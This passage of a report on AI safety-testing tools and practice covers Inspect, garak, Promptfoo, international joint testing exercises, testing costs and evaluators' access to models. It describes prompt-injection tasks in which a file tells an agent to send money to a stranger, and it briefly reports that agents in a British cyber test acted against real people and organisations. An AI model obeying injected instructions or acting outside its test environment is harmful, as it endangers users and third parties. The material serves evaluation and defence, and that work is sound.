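| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

The gaps between the platforms are small compared with the uncertainty in each estimate. With Inspect, for example, the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 106 to 1,258 minutes. But when METR compared results task by task, as in the paired comparisons described earlier, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria. METR suspects that these models were sensitive to the prompts and the agent program, and that Vivaria's happened to suit them slightly better. On the new set of tasks, three models were tested on both platforms, and each model's time horizon differed by at most three minutes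 between them.

Most of the change in METR's published estimates came from the tasks and from random variation. METR had added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. Some of the old tasks were confusing, had faulty scoring or were easy to cheat on. The new set had 31 tasks that would take a person at least eight hours, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. Inspect can run all 31, but getting the missing times requires finding skilled people to spend a day or more on each task.

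METR then built Hawk on top of Inspect and released it too. According to METR's *Inspect Hawk*, the user lists tasks, agents and models in one file, and Hawk runs every combination. Hawk sets up an isolated environment for each run, manages the connections to model providers and stores the results in a searchable database. Administrators can control who may run a particular model or read its logs. Users can also use Inspect Scout to scan old transcripts for signs of cheating.

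Hawk suits organisations that run many evaluations regularly. It needs several Amazon cloud services, some of which stay on when nobody is testing. It also has a local mode that runs the same file on one computer, which may be enough for a small team.

A member of METR's staff told the AI Security Institute that Inspect was "absolutely central" to METR's evaluations. That shows how much METR relies on Inspect now, but not what METR would have done without it. METR already had a working platform and would presumably have kept improving it.

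As a hypothetical example, suppose a group like this has 200 staff-weeks a year. It spends 30 on maintaining its own framework and ten on each evaluation, so it completes 17 evaluations. If adopting Inspect, which is free, cuts maintenance to ten weeks, the group can complete 19. The first year's gain is smaller if moving the old tests takes six weeks. Inspect therefore adds about two evaluations a year, even though all 19 run on it. For a group that could never have built a framework, it might make every completed evaluation possible.

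The switch to Inspect also leaves fewer evaluators with a second system on which to notice a mistake. METR found the difference in GPT-4o's scores because it had two independently built platforms to compare. According to the *Vivaria* documentation, METR is now winding down new features on the older platform and recommends Inspect for new projects. Apollo has also abandoned its own framework. The monoculture risk that Abbas and colleagues saw in shared tests thus extends to the framework. METR's comparison is somewhat reassuring because the differences were small, but it covered only a few models and particular versions of the software.

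### Academics and students

An academic without Inspect or garak can usually write a few hundred lines of code, run an experiment and publish a paper. The free tool then matters most to people who want to repeat the experiment. Chu and colleagues found that published code often fails to run for anyone else. Others have a much better chance of running a test if the researcher builds it in Inspect and records the version.

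This also makes it hard to credit safety findings to the tools. An academic may use Inspect only to send questions to a model and save the answers, while the finding comes from the questions. To credit Inspect, we would have to know whether the researcher would have given up without it, and few researchers have any reason to mention that in a paper.

Several studies that used garak, such as those by Brokman and colleagues and Erez and colleagues, are more informative about garak than about the models they scanned. The researchers worked mainly in company laboratories. Because garak is open source, these outsiders could inspect its scoring rules, replace them and measure the difference, which would be much harder with a paid product. Anyone who relies on garak benefits if its developers act on this scrutiny.

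Free tools also let newcomers contribute without building a framework first. *Extending Inspect Framework (2025)* describes how trainee researchers in a mentoring programme at the Cambridge AI Safety Hub connected Inspect to Weights & Biases, a service for recording and comparing experiments. They had found evaluation "messy" because each benchmark has its own quirks, scripts and formats, and results can be awkward to handle even after a successful run.

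The trainees' complaint is useful evidence about how the tools fit into practical work, because they needed a good way to keep track of results as well as to get tests running. The project produced software rather than a finding about a model. It widened testing capacity if other researchers used the extension to run or understand tests they would otherwise have abandoned.

User feedback is more informative than a download count, but it depends on who replies. The eight people who sent Arcadia Impact detailed comments on Inspect Evals all worked for government institutes and knew enough to notice silent failures. A beginner who hit the same failures might have reported the results without noticing them.

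### Small developers and companies

Small developers publish the least about their use of these tools. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* invites users to submit examples of how they used each tool, but its entry for Inspect has none. Apollo and METR both use Inspect heavily, so the empty entry suggests that users don't submit examples to such directories.

Promptfoo's owners claim much wider use. Webster and D'Angelo, in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, write that more than 350,000 developers have used it, that 130,000 are active each month, and that teams at over a quarter of the Fortune 500, which would be more than 125 companies, rely on it. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* instead gives more than 125,000 developers and "30-plus" Fortune 500 companies. The developer figures would roughly agree if The Next Web counted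 only active users, but the company figures differ by a factor of about four.

Even an accurate count of Promptfoo's active users wouldn't show how many of them test for safety. Promptfoo began as a framework for evaluating prompts and model behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026). An active user may be running thousands of attacks on a bank's chatbot or checking which of two prompts produces a better product description.

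Webster and D'Angelo found that adversarial testing for security, safety and other behavioural risks was the biggest obstacle to releasing AI products, especially at large companies. This is good evidence of demand for these tests, though it comes from people who were selling a solution. It also suggests why some of the tests may be shallow. A team that needs a satisfactory report to release a product has little incentive to look for failures the report doesn't have to cover. Another team might use the same requirement to get time and money for a proper investigation.

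Published safety tests would help settle which of these is more common if developers gave enough detail. Suppose a small company writes in its model card, the document released with a model, that the model "passed a garak scan". Readers can't tell which version or attacks the company used, how many times it sent each prompt, whether anyone checked the answers, or whether the company changed anything as a result. If the card said that the scan exposed a leak of private data, a developer fixed it, and the old prompts and some new ones then failed to reproduce it, readers would have evidence that the test was useful.

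Whether garak leads to additional testing depends on the company. A firm with no security staff would probably never have written its own library of attacks, so its first garak scan is likely to be a test it would not otherwise have run. The scan may catch an embarrassing failure in an afternoon, but the firm may gain nothing more if nobody there can interpret the results or write the next test.

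Skills other than machine learning also matter, however. The insurer's compliance officer knows little about how language models work, but she can recognise a promise to pay a claim. She might have typed a dozen prompts into the chatbot by hand before, but with Inspect and some help from a programmer, she can run her own 200 prompts after every update. She could plausibly gain more than Apollo does, because she previously had no practical way to use her expert knowledge at scale.

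### Who pays for the tools and controls them

Inspect, garak and PyRIT are free to use, but their maintainers are paid. The British government funds much of the work on Inspect through the AI Security Institute, and Microsoft pays for PyRIT. Leon Derczynski began garak in 2023 and its copyright notice still names him, but NVIDIA now hosts the code and handles enquiries about it. The services that garak can scan include NVIDIA's own platform for running models.

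In Manifund's *1 month full time contributing software to inspect*, an experienced open-source developer asks donors for about $15,000 to replace a month's industry salary. The proposed work includes tools for diagnosing failed test runs, dashboards for results, and fixes for known problems. One risk the developer names is not learning Inspect's code quickly enough. A month of skilled maintenance can cost about as much as 1,000 of the full garak scans that Erez and colleagues ran, and much of that month may be spent learning the code.

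The MIT licence on Inspect and Promptfoo lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the released code, and garak's Apache licence gives similar rights. If an owner closes a later version, users can therefore carry on with the earlier one. But a tool that nobody maintains will gradually become less useful as model providers change their services and attackers change their methods. Inspect's developers release fixes and new features often, so the right to copy the code protects users only if somebody has the resources to keep the copy up to date.

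Whoever controls a tool's maintenance also decides which problems get attention first. Apollo raised this as a drawback of Inspect, although it was confident the team would maintain the software for at least a few years. A government may put national security tests ahead of tests for consumer chatbots, and a company may favour work that helps sell its chips, cloud services or models. Outsiders can propose changes, but the owner decides whether to accept them.

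### Promptfoo after its sale to OpenAI

Promptfoo has the most serious conflict of interest. On 9 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had agreed to buy the company. It planned to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for companies to create and run AI agents, and to continue the open-source project. Promptfoo's GitHub page now describes the tool as part of OpenAI and says it remains open source under the MIT licence.

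The founders promised to keep supporting models from a range of providers. Work on the code seems to have continued after the sale. The project's page showed 8,187 changes at one point after the announcement, and a later copy shows 8,699, though whoever made the copy could have made some of the extra changes. These records suggest that OpenAI has not closed or abandoned the free version, but they don't show whether the best new features will go into it or into Frontier.

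Before OpenAI bought it, Promptfoo was a 23-person company backed by investors including Insight Partners and Andreessen Horowitz. It had commercial interests too, but it wasn't a frontier developer. A customer who uses Promptfoo to choose between an OpenAI model and a rival's now relies on software that OpenAI owns. OpenAI could influence the comparison without breaking any promise, for instance by spending more time on attacks that its own models resist or by being slower to fix a faulty connection to a rival's model. These records show no sign that it has done either.

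Because the code is open, outsiders can check whether the tool has become biased towards OpenAI since the sale. They could run the last version from before the sale and the current one several times on the same models, then read a sample of the answers that the two versions score differently. If OpenAI's models moved up the ranking, the testers could look for the change in attacks or scoring that caused it. A legitimate correction might also favour OpenAI, so the ranking alone wouldn't prove bias. The comparison would require money for several thousand model calls and the skill to judge the disputed answers, and most small companies that depend on the free version don't have a team with both.

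## Government testing with shared tools

Governments can pay for comparisons that most users of free tools can't afford. Several have run the same tests on the same models through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to see whether they would get the same results. They founded the network in November 2024, and its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. It has published three joint exercises, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found none after the third. The members mainly wanted to compare methods, so the exercises are better evidence about shared testing than about the safety of any model.

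| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the models | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, with separate runs by Australia and Japan | Singapore for fraud and data leakage, with variations by France and South Korea; UK, EU and Australia for hacking |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Two unnamed models for each half |
| Tasks | Maths, reading, general knowledge | Harmful requests and jailbreaks | Fraud, data leakage, hacking |
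| Languages | 14, in the knowledge test | 10 | 9, for fraud and leakage |
| Software | Moonshot and Inspect | Moonshot | Moonshot and Inspect |

Moonshot is Singapore's open-source toolkit for testing language models.

### Three scores for one model

In the first exercise, all three institutes gave Llama the same school maths problems, with eight worked examples and an instruction to reason step by step. Singapore's first score was 89.9%, and the American score was 96.4%. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), the teams then shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to the code that extracted the final answer from the model's text and to limits on the length of its reasoning. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%, so the test setup had caused about six in ten of the mistakes it first recorded. The British score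 was 94.8%.

A reading test produced a wider gap, which debugging could not close because the three countries prompted the model differently. The UK gave it plain instructions and got a score of 73.3. The US asked it to reason first, spent time improving the prompt and got 82.7. Singapore gave basic instructions and four examples and got 77.5. All three results may be correct, because careful prompting measures something closer to the model's best performance. A buyer who saw only the scores might think they came from three different models.

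The teams used two platforms, but they traced the maths gap to choices that users make on either one. Using the same platform would have helped only if they had also used the same settings. They discussed registering their methods before future tests so that they would find such differences earlier.

### Ten languages on one platform

Singapore ran nearly all of the second exercise on Moonshot, and the other institutes supplied language skills. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes 699 English prompts, 251 of them from CyberSecEval's prompt injection set. The institutes translated the prompts into nine languages, had native speakers check the translations, and labelled the answers by hand.

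Safeguards were slightly weaker in other languages than in English, but results stayed within about 10–15% of the English ones. Both models were weakest at resisting jailbreaks. The institutes also found problems that would mislead a simple scorer. Answers in French, Japanese, Korean and Farsi tended to avoid direct refusals, which speakers might find impolite, so even a translated list of English-style refusal phrases would miss many refusals. In Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, some answers opened with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions, so a scorer that treats a warning as a refusal would mark them as safe.

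Vij and colleagues concluded that a model-based scorer was a promising baseline but that people still had to check subtle cases. They also state that both tested models have 20 to 30 billion parameters. That fits Gemma 2, but the open-weight Mistral Large has 123 billion, so anyone repeating the exercise would first have to find out which Mistral model was tested.

### Agents, fraud and leaked data

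The third exercise tested agents. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that Singapore gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, for a total of 2,808 runs. The models had simulated tools such as email and file readers. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as creating a fake identity. Others were innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained an instruction to send money to a stranger. A third group contained a trap, such as a password in one of the tweets the agent was asked to post. Two other models judged the agents' behaviour, and people also labelled the runs.

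The larger model, Model A, passed 46% of tasks on average, and Model B passed 23%. These rates are much lower than in the second exercise, where the best categories reached about 99%, but a failed run didn't necessarily involve harm. A model also failed if it refused an innocent task or couldn't work the tools in the third group. In English, about 30% of innocent tasks failed because the agent couldn't carry them out.

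Incompetence could also make an agent look safe. The Canadian team found that both models did better in Farsi than in English when the user was innocent, even when a file contained a hidden attack. The team thinks this is because the models were worse at following the injected Farsi instructions, and expects them to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable. The French team concluded that an overall pass rate is extremely difficult to interpret, and recommended a separate rate for each kind of task.

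Translation caused other problems because the institutes had to translate parts of the tools' code as well as the prompts. The Canadians left tool names in English, as Farsi-speaking programmers do. The Hindi version replaced M-Pesa, a Kenyan payment service, with Airtel Money. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the matching tool, the tool stopped working. In one Hindi task, an agent translated people's names into English and failed because the tool required an exact match.

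A gap between two languages could therefore come from the model, the translation or a broken tool. It could also be chance, because the published results come from one run per task. Model A passed 57.1% of tasks in English and 47.4% in Farsi. If we treat these as separate samples of 156, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 21 points. Comparing the runs task by task would probably narrow the interval, but wouldn't show which failures the translators caused.

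### Disagreement between people and scorers

UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the two judge models disagreed with the human labels about 23% and 28% of the time on average. Disagreement ranged from 15% to 41% across languages and was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. One judge officially supported only English, which may explain some of its errors.

In most languages the judges were more lenient than people. When an agent started on a criminal request and then paused to ask for details, people failed it for partly complying, but some judges passed it because it had not finished. The judges also classified a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. In Mandarin, however, both judges were stricter than people.

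The human annotators also sometimes disagreed with one another about whether sending personal data to a doctor without anonymising it was a leak, and whether unblocking a website was always unsafe. Some labelled every run a pass or a failure, while others were more willing to mark runs as impossible to judge. Seah and colleagues recommend agreeing on how to judge such cases before testing starts. That requires people from different countries to discuss what counts as harm, which a common file format does little to speed up.

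### One set of hacking tests in three places

The UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran the hacking half of the exercise on two open-weight models, called E and F. They used 40 tasks from Cybench and 79 from Intercode, with ten attempts at each task. The US didn't take part, but the Cybench code came from its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

The three institutes first ran the same baseline to make sure their setups matched, then divided up the variations. Common software helped them combine their results in a single analysis with HiBayES, the British institute's statistics package. But the statistical model they chose had no term for which institute ran a test, so it can't show how closely the three would have agreed if each had run every variation.

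Most of the settings they varied made little difference. Rewording the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools had no significant effect on the success rate. The choice of test collection mattered most, and Cybench was much harder than the other. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, lowered Model E's accuracy but not Model F's. This is probably because Model F was also restricted to the 64 most probable next words or word fragments, so the same temperature didn't produce the same randomness in both. The detailed results consistently show the drop in Model E, but the list of best practices that follows them and UK AISI's summary both attribute it to Model F. Someone has probably swapped the labels.

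Doubling Model E's limit of 2.5 million tokens barely helped on Cybench, even though the model had reached that limit in 81% of its failed attempts. The model was often stuck, and in 55% of all samples it repeated nearly the same reasoning in consecutive steps. Counting the failures that reach the token limit is a useful first check on whether the limit is too low, but a tester also has to raise the limit or read some transcripts. The two models stopped improving before a million tokens, far below the budgets that the British institute later found useful for newer models.

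Faults in the tests caused some failures. The instructions for one Intercode task referred to a file called "encrypt.txt" when the real name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of a faulty environment in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's, although agents could still solve many of those tasks another way. These faults are now public because several teams read the transcripts, so future users can correct them.

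### What institutes need besides software

Every member could use Moonshot and Inspect for free, but their roles differed widely. Adan and colleagues classified what each institute did in the three exercises and found that the leaders both ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks and their accompanying tools, translated and labelled data in Kiswahili, and helped analyse the hacking results. No document records Kenya running a model, and none records Canada doing so either, although it is a rich country.

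The records can't show whether the two countries chose these roles. Money for computing probably doesn't fully explain them, because rerunning ten tasks in one language would cost little. Adan and colleagues emphasise control instead, noting that Singapore's instruments scored Kenya's tasks and that the public record shows no right for Kenya to rerun the test or reuse its tools. They add that Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but that the public record shows no dedicated computing.

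The exercises also needed many people. The second had 46 listed contributors and the third had 70, many of them included for their knowledge of a language. Few institutes have that many specialists of their own. Australia, for example, drew on researchers at Data61, part of its national science agency, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

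Budgets differ widely. The task force that became the British institute began in 2023 with £100 million, and by May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers. Canada gave its institute C$50 million over five years. These sums cover research as well as testing, so they don't show what an evaluation costs, but the British money paid for much of the software now shared by everyone. Even a well-funded institute can struggle to keep its test environment secure. In 2026 the British institute disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations.

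### National programmes and the test of Kimi K3

CAISI and UK AISI have also tested models together outside the network since 2024. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (unrelated to Singapore's toolkit). According to UK AISI, Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. A British study earlier that month estimated that two other open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were four to seven months behind closed models, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

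Governments can test a model like Kimi K3 without asking its developer for access, which increases testing capacity. The result also deserves outside checking, because the two institutes aren't entirely independent of the competition they are measuring. NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses CAISI, says that the center will "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. Anyone with enough computing power can repeat the public parts of such a test if they give every model a large token budget.

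Singapore has put more of its effort into applications. It publishes Moonshot's datasets and scoring methods, and its Global AI Assurance Pilot paired companies that use generative AI with specialist testing firms. That arrangement would suit a company like the insurer. Japan supplied 48 of the privacy prompts for the second exercise from AnswerCarefully, a national collection. France and South Korea used the third exercise to test their own ideas, including a judge prompt that no longer asked the model to identify the type of task it was marking.

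### What the network has agreed

The network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025 and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed focus on long-term priorities. The members next published guidance on how to test.

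In February 2026, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed eight points of agreement, including that evaluators should decide what they want to learn before they start, report their methods so that others can repeat them, and include estimates of uncertainty. Even evaluators with few resources should check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts. Most of these points address problems that the members had met in their own exercises. The members hadn't agreed on how much information to publish, how flexible a report template should be, or how to test a whole AI system rather than the model inside it.

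In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance document, *Best Practice* (2026), on automated evaluation of language models. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the document covers choosing benchmarks, keeping settings and scoring comparable, getting the best performance out of a model, and finding bugs. It complements CAISI's guidance on automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2. The network's document is written for independent evaluators and organisations that assess models for governments and businesses.

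The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) defines automated evaluation as scoring individual items "without direct human judgement", often with a language model. Evaluators who use this method on agents should also label a sample of runs themselves, because the verdicts of the network's own automated judges often differed from people's.

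Three members published separate posts on the open questions. France's institute advises evaluators with limited resources to start with light tests and go deeper where they find a signal, provided they know what decision the results will inform. Canada's institute favours being open about aims and methods but would withhold dangerous material, such as data on chemical weapons or detailed jailbreaks. Singapore's institute discusses how to build realistic tests of whole systems, which is the problem the insurer faces. The network plans to give agents particular attention next.

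### What the law asks for

Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Developers of models that pose systemic risks must evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and document their adversarial testing. The Act doesn't name a tool. The accompanying code of practice calls for valid and reproducible evaluations, but this standard is general and has no pass mark. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts. Its AI Office has some testing experience. *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (European Commission, 2025) describes hacking tests it ran with the UK and Australia.

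These duties fall on the company that develops the model, so they do little to make the insurer test its own chatbot. In the United States, Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, and California plans to create a register of AI auditors. A deadline and a register can lead to audits, but they don't set how many prompts an auditor should send or whether the auditor should check the scorer.

If legislators filled that gap by requiring a minimum score on a named test, the rule would be fragile, because scores depend on how the test is run. With a pass mark of 95% on the maths problems in the first joint exercise, Llama would have passed in the US and failed in the UK. In Singapore it would have failed until the engineers corrected their code. A company could also choose the settings that gave its model the best score, or tune the model to the published prompts.

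A compulsory scan could still find many faults that nobody is looking for now. Suppose that 100 companies each have one serious fault in a chatbot. Eighty do no testing, and the other 20 run tests that find the fault half the time, so they find ten faults. A law then requires all of them to run a standard scan that finds 30% of such faults. Even if the 20 companies drop their own tests, the scan finds 30 faults, three times as many as before.

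However, the 20 careful companies now find six faults instead of ten. If their systems are the ones that could do the most damage, the four extra faults they miss might matter more than the 24 the scan finds elsewhere. This loss is avoidable, because it occurs only if companies substitute the scan for their own tests. They are more likely to do so if a pass protects them from liability or counts as formal proof of safety, even though the insurer's chatbot could pass every probe in garak and keep promising payouts.

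A better rule would require evidence of the test's quality. In 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a voluntary standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Adan and colleagues describe it as requiring that evaluators have sufficient access to the model, enough computing and time, and freedom to choose their methods and present their results. But a demanding minimum can exclude small evaluators. Adan and colleagues could check eight evaluations with African involvement against AEF-1. None documented all of its conditions, and they expect that few academic evaluations anywhere would.

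A regulator could avoid most of that cost by scaling its demands to the possible harm. An ordinary chatbot might need a basic scan, some tests written for its particular use, and a hand-labelled sample showing how often the scorer is wrong. The insurer's compliance officer could produce all three. For a model that might help with cyberattacks, the regulator could also require testing with large token budgets and an outside team with access to the model before release.

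## Case reports on cost, model access and secure test environments

A regulator can demand large token budgets and access to unreleased models, but a tester who has only free software has neither. The software also doesn't come with staff to monitor an agent that may act outside its test. Published testing costs, disputes over access and a series of security incidents in 2026 give some idea of how much these gaps matter.

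### What a test costs

A full garak scan costs about $15 in model fees, which almost any company can afford. Agentic tests cost more because the model works for longer and testers have to repeat each task on each model. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, an average of $1.84 each. At that average, testing one more model on all nine benchmarks would cost roughly $4,400, though prices vary widely between models.

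The longest hacking tests are much more expensive. Zero Energy is a simulated company network that AISI built to see whether a model could take control of a well-defended system. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and cost $429 per solve. By comparison, the longest runs in AISI's earlier study of token budgets cost about $10 on average.

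| Test | Published cost | What $10,000 would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Full garak scan | About $15 | About 670 scans |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | About $40,000 | A quarter of the whole exercise |
| Zero Energy with GPT-6.2 Astra | $168 for the median run | 59 runs |
| Zero Energy with GPT-6 Astra | $429 per solve | 23 solves |

The newer model did the same job for well under half the price. Cheaper runs make it easier to repeat old tests, but they help less with keeping up with newer models. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy in every completed run, so evaluators can no longer use it to tell which is more capable and will probably need a longer or harder test.

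Model fees are only part of the cost. AISI built the network with the American security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review its design. Someone should also read the transcript after each run. If a specialist needs two hours for this and charges $60 an hour, each run costs $288, and the $10,000 grant pays for 34 runs instead of 59.

Thirty-four runs are plenty if the model usually succeeds. If it always fails, they leave a good deal of doubt. To be 95% confident that a model's success rate is below *p*, a tester who sees no successes needs at least this many independent runs:

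$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

With 34 failures in a row, the tester can rule out only success rates above about 8%. Ruling out rates above 1% takes 299 runs, or about $86,000 including the reading. The difference matters because a criminal whose attack succeeds one time in 50 may be willing to try it 50 times.

The insurer doesn't have this problem because its chatbot's answers are short and cost little to produce or read. Cost mainly prevents small groups from running tests that combine long tasks, expensive models and rare successes.

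### Stopping once the estimate is precise

Evaluators usually decide in advance how many times to run each task. They then pay for as many runs of a task the model nearly always completes as of one it completes half the time, although the first result becomes clear much sooner. The standard approximation for the number of runs needed to estimate a success rate *p* to within ±*h*, with 95% confidence, is:

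$$n \approx \frac{3.84\,p(1-p)}{h^2}$$

Estimating a success rate to within five percentage points takes about 384 runs if the rate is 50% and about 73 if it is 95%. A tester who planned 400 runs for each of two such tasks could skip more than 300 on the easier one.

In 2026, AISI released optstop, a free package for deciding where to continue testing during an Inspect run. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch treats an evaluation as a measurement that continues only where the answer is still uncertain. As results arrive, optstop updates a range of plausible values for the model's success rate on each task and group of tasks. It uses a hierarchical statistical model to combine evidence from related tasks while allowing some to be harder than others.

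According to AISI's *Optimal stopping*, the package stops sampling if the range is narrow enough or has stopped changing. If neither happens, the evaluation uses its full planned budget. The range can stop changing while it is still wide, so the tester should report the range as well as the score.

optstop requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, because the formula above can call for too few runs to detect rare successes. At a true success rate of 0.5%, the formula calls for only eight runs, and the model would fail all eight 96% of the time. The estimate would look precise, but the tester would have missed the kind of result that dangerous capability tests are meant to find.

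AISI reports that optstop saved 57% to 97% of planned runs without affecting the estimated scores. AISI tested it in nine settings, covering three kinds of scoring and three levels of model performance, on public benchmarks such as MATH and GPQA Diamond. *Knowing When to Stop* describes a design with 200 questions and ten repeats of each, or 2,000 planned runs, of which optstop used about 60 to 860.

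That plan was generous, since asking each of the 200 questions once would already save 90%, usually with only a modest loss of precision. AISI acknowledges that optstop may save less on a leaner design. The tests also covered questions and written answers, so they don't establish how much optstop would save on a network attack that takes 15 hours. But even a small saving would be worth having there. A team that planned 20 runs at $168 each and stopped after 12 would save $1,344.

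optstop reduces the number of runs and leaves the length of each one alone. A tester can therefore use it without cutting the token budget.

A cautious user can first apply the package to a finished evaluation, or have it report what it would have skipped while the full test runs. The package also records the reason for every stop. The tasks must be in random order, because a run that began with all the easy ones would give a misleading early estimate.

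Users can write their own rule with Inspect's built-in feature, described in AISI's *Early Stopping*. For example, a rule could skip the remaining repeats of a question that the model has answered correctly several times.

Homemade rules for when to stop a test can produce false alarms, however. If a tester compares two equally good models, checks the result five times during the test and stops at the first "significant" gap, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 14%. Statisticians have long had methods, known as sequential testing, that allow for repeated checks. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, call for AI evaluators to adopt these methods instead of fixed-size benchmarks.

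### What outsiders can test

A tester who can pay for a run may still lack access to the right model. AISI's Zero Energy models had their safeguards disabled, and the released version would probably refuse much of the work for a member of the public who paid $168 for a run.

| Form of access | What a tester can examine | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The released model together with its filters | Unreleased versions, the model without filters and often its full reasoning |
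| Open weights | The model itself, including its internal activity | Closed models, and any filters the developer runs on its own service |
| Agreement with the developer | Unreleased models, versions with safeguards off and reasoning records, if the developer allows it | Whatever the developer withholds |

The public interface suits the insurer, because its customers will use the model with the filters on. Testers learn much less from it about what would happen if the filters failed. Suppose one model complies with 60% of harmful requests but a filter blocks 95% of those answers, while another model has no filter and complies with 3%. An outsider would measure a 3% attack success rate for both. If an attacker bypassed the filter, the first system's rate would rise to 60%.

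The same ambiguity affects tests of hacking ability. Developers have added cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests or behaviour. If a student runs a public hacking benchmark on a filtered model and gets a low score, the score alone may not show whether the model couldn't do the tasks or a filter blocked it. AISI can ask for a version without the classifiers, but a student usually can't. Stricter cyber limits therefore protect the public but make independent capability tests less informative. Some models have no publicly available version, even with filters. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, only approved partners could use Claude Mythos 5.1 when it launched in September 2026.

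Testers who use open-weight models avoid both the filters and the need for permission. They can also keep an exact copy of the model, so a supplier's updates don't change their results. But they need the hardware to run it, and in mid-2026 the leading open-weight models were still some months behind closed ones on cyber tasks.

Full access to a closed model depends on the developer's consent. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes work announced in 2025 in which Anthropic and OpenAI let the British institute, AISI, and its American counterpart examine their safeguards. The arrangement was voluntary, and Anthropic later released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI to test. ITPro, citing Politico, then reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold further new models from AISI until American authorities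 had tested them.

The dispute seems to have eased. In October, Britain's AI minister said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that he did not name every model, and he warned against assuming that access to another country's technology is permanent. AISI has skilled staff, a large budget and a record of finding problems, so if it can be denied access to a release, smaller evaluators can't expect better access.

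Under a newer arrangement, outside evaluators would work inside the companies. Anthropic has said that its "embedded evaluators" will have access comparable to an employee's, so they could observe training and talk to staff as well as test the finished model. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the first will be Accenture, a consultancy that already runs a joint business group with Anthropic and that Anthropic will pay directly. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would bring their own funding. Anthropic would not pay these evaluators, but it would still control their access.

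### Protection for good-faith testers

Someone who tests a public model without an agreement may also break its terms of use, since many prompts needed for safety tests look like misuse. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) warned that researchers might avoid such work, or keep quiet about their findings, for fear of a lawsuit or a closed account. They proposed that companies commit to a legal and a technical safe harbour. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to take legal action against research done in good faith and reported responsibly. Under the technical safe harbour, it would not suspend the researcher's account for that work, or would at least offer a fair appeal.

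The second promise may matter more in practice, because a lawsuit is unlikely but a suspended account can abruptly end a project. If the insurer runs its chatbot and its tests on the same account, a few hundred hostile prompts could conceivably get the account suspended and take the chatbot offline too. The compliance officer should ask the supplier for written permission to run the tests and use a separate account for them.

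A company can't excuse everyone who claims to be a researcher, because criminals would make the same claim. Longpre and colleagues suggested that trusted third parties such as universities could vouch for applicants, so that companies wouldn't choose all their own critics. This would help academics more than it would help testers who belong to no institution.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) widened the proposal to include standard reports of flaws in AI systems, disclosure programmes that cover more than conventional security bugs, and a way to pass each report to every company the flaw may affect. The same jailbreak often works on several companies' models, and a tester who finds one shouldn't have to work out which companies to tell.

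Adoption has been partial. Longpre and colleagues reported that OpenAI extended its existing protection for security researchers to some research on model vulnerabilities and to academic work on model safety. This helps the researchers it covers, but such a promise doesn't oblige the company to switch off a filter or share an unreleased model.

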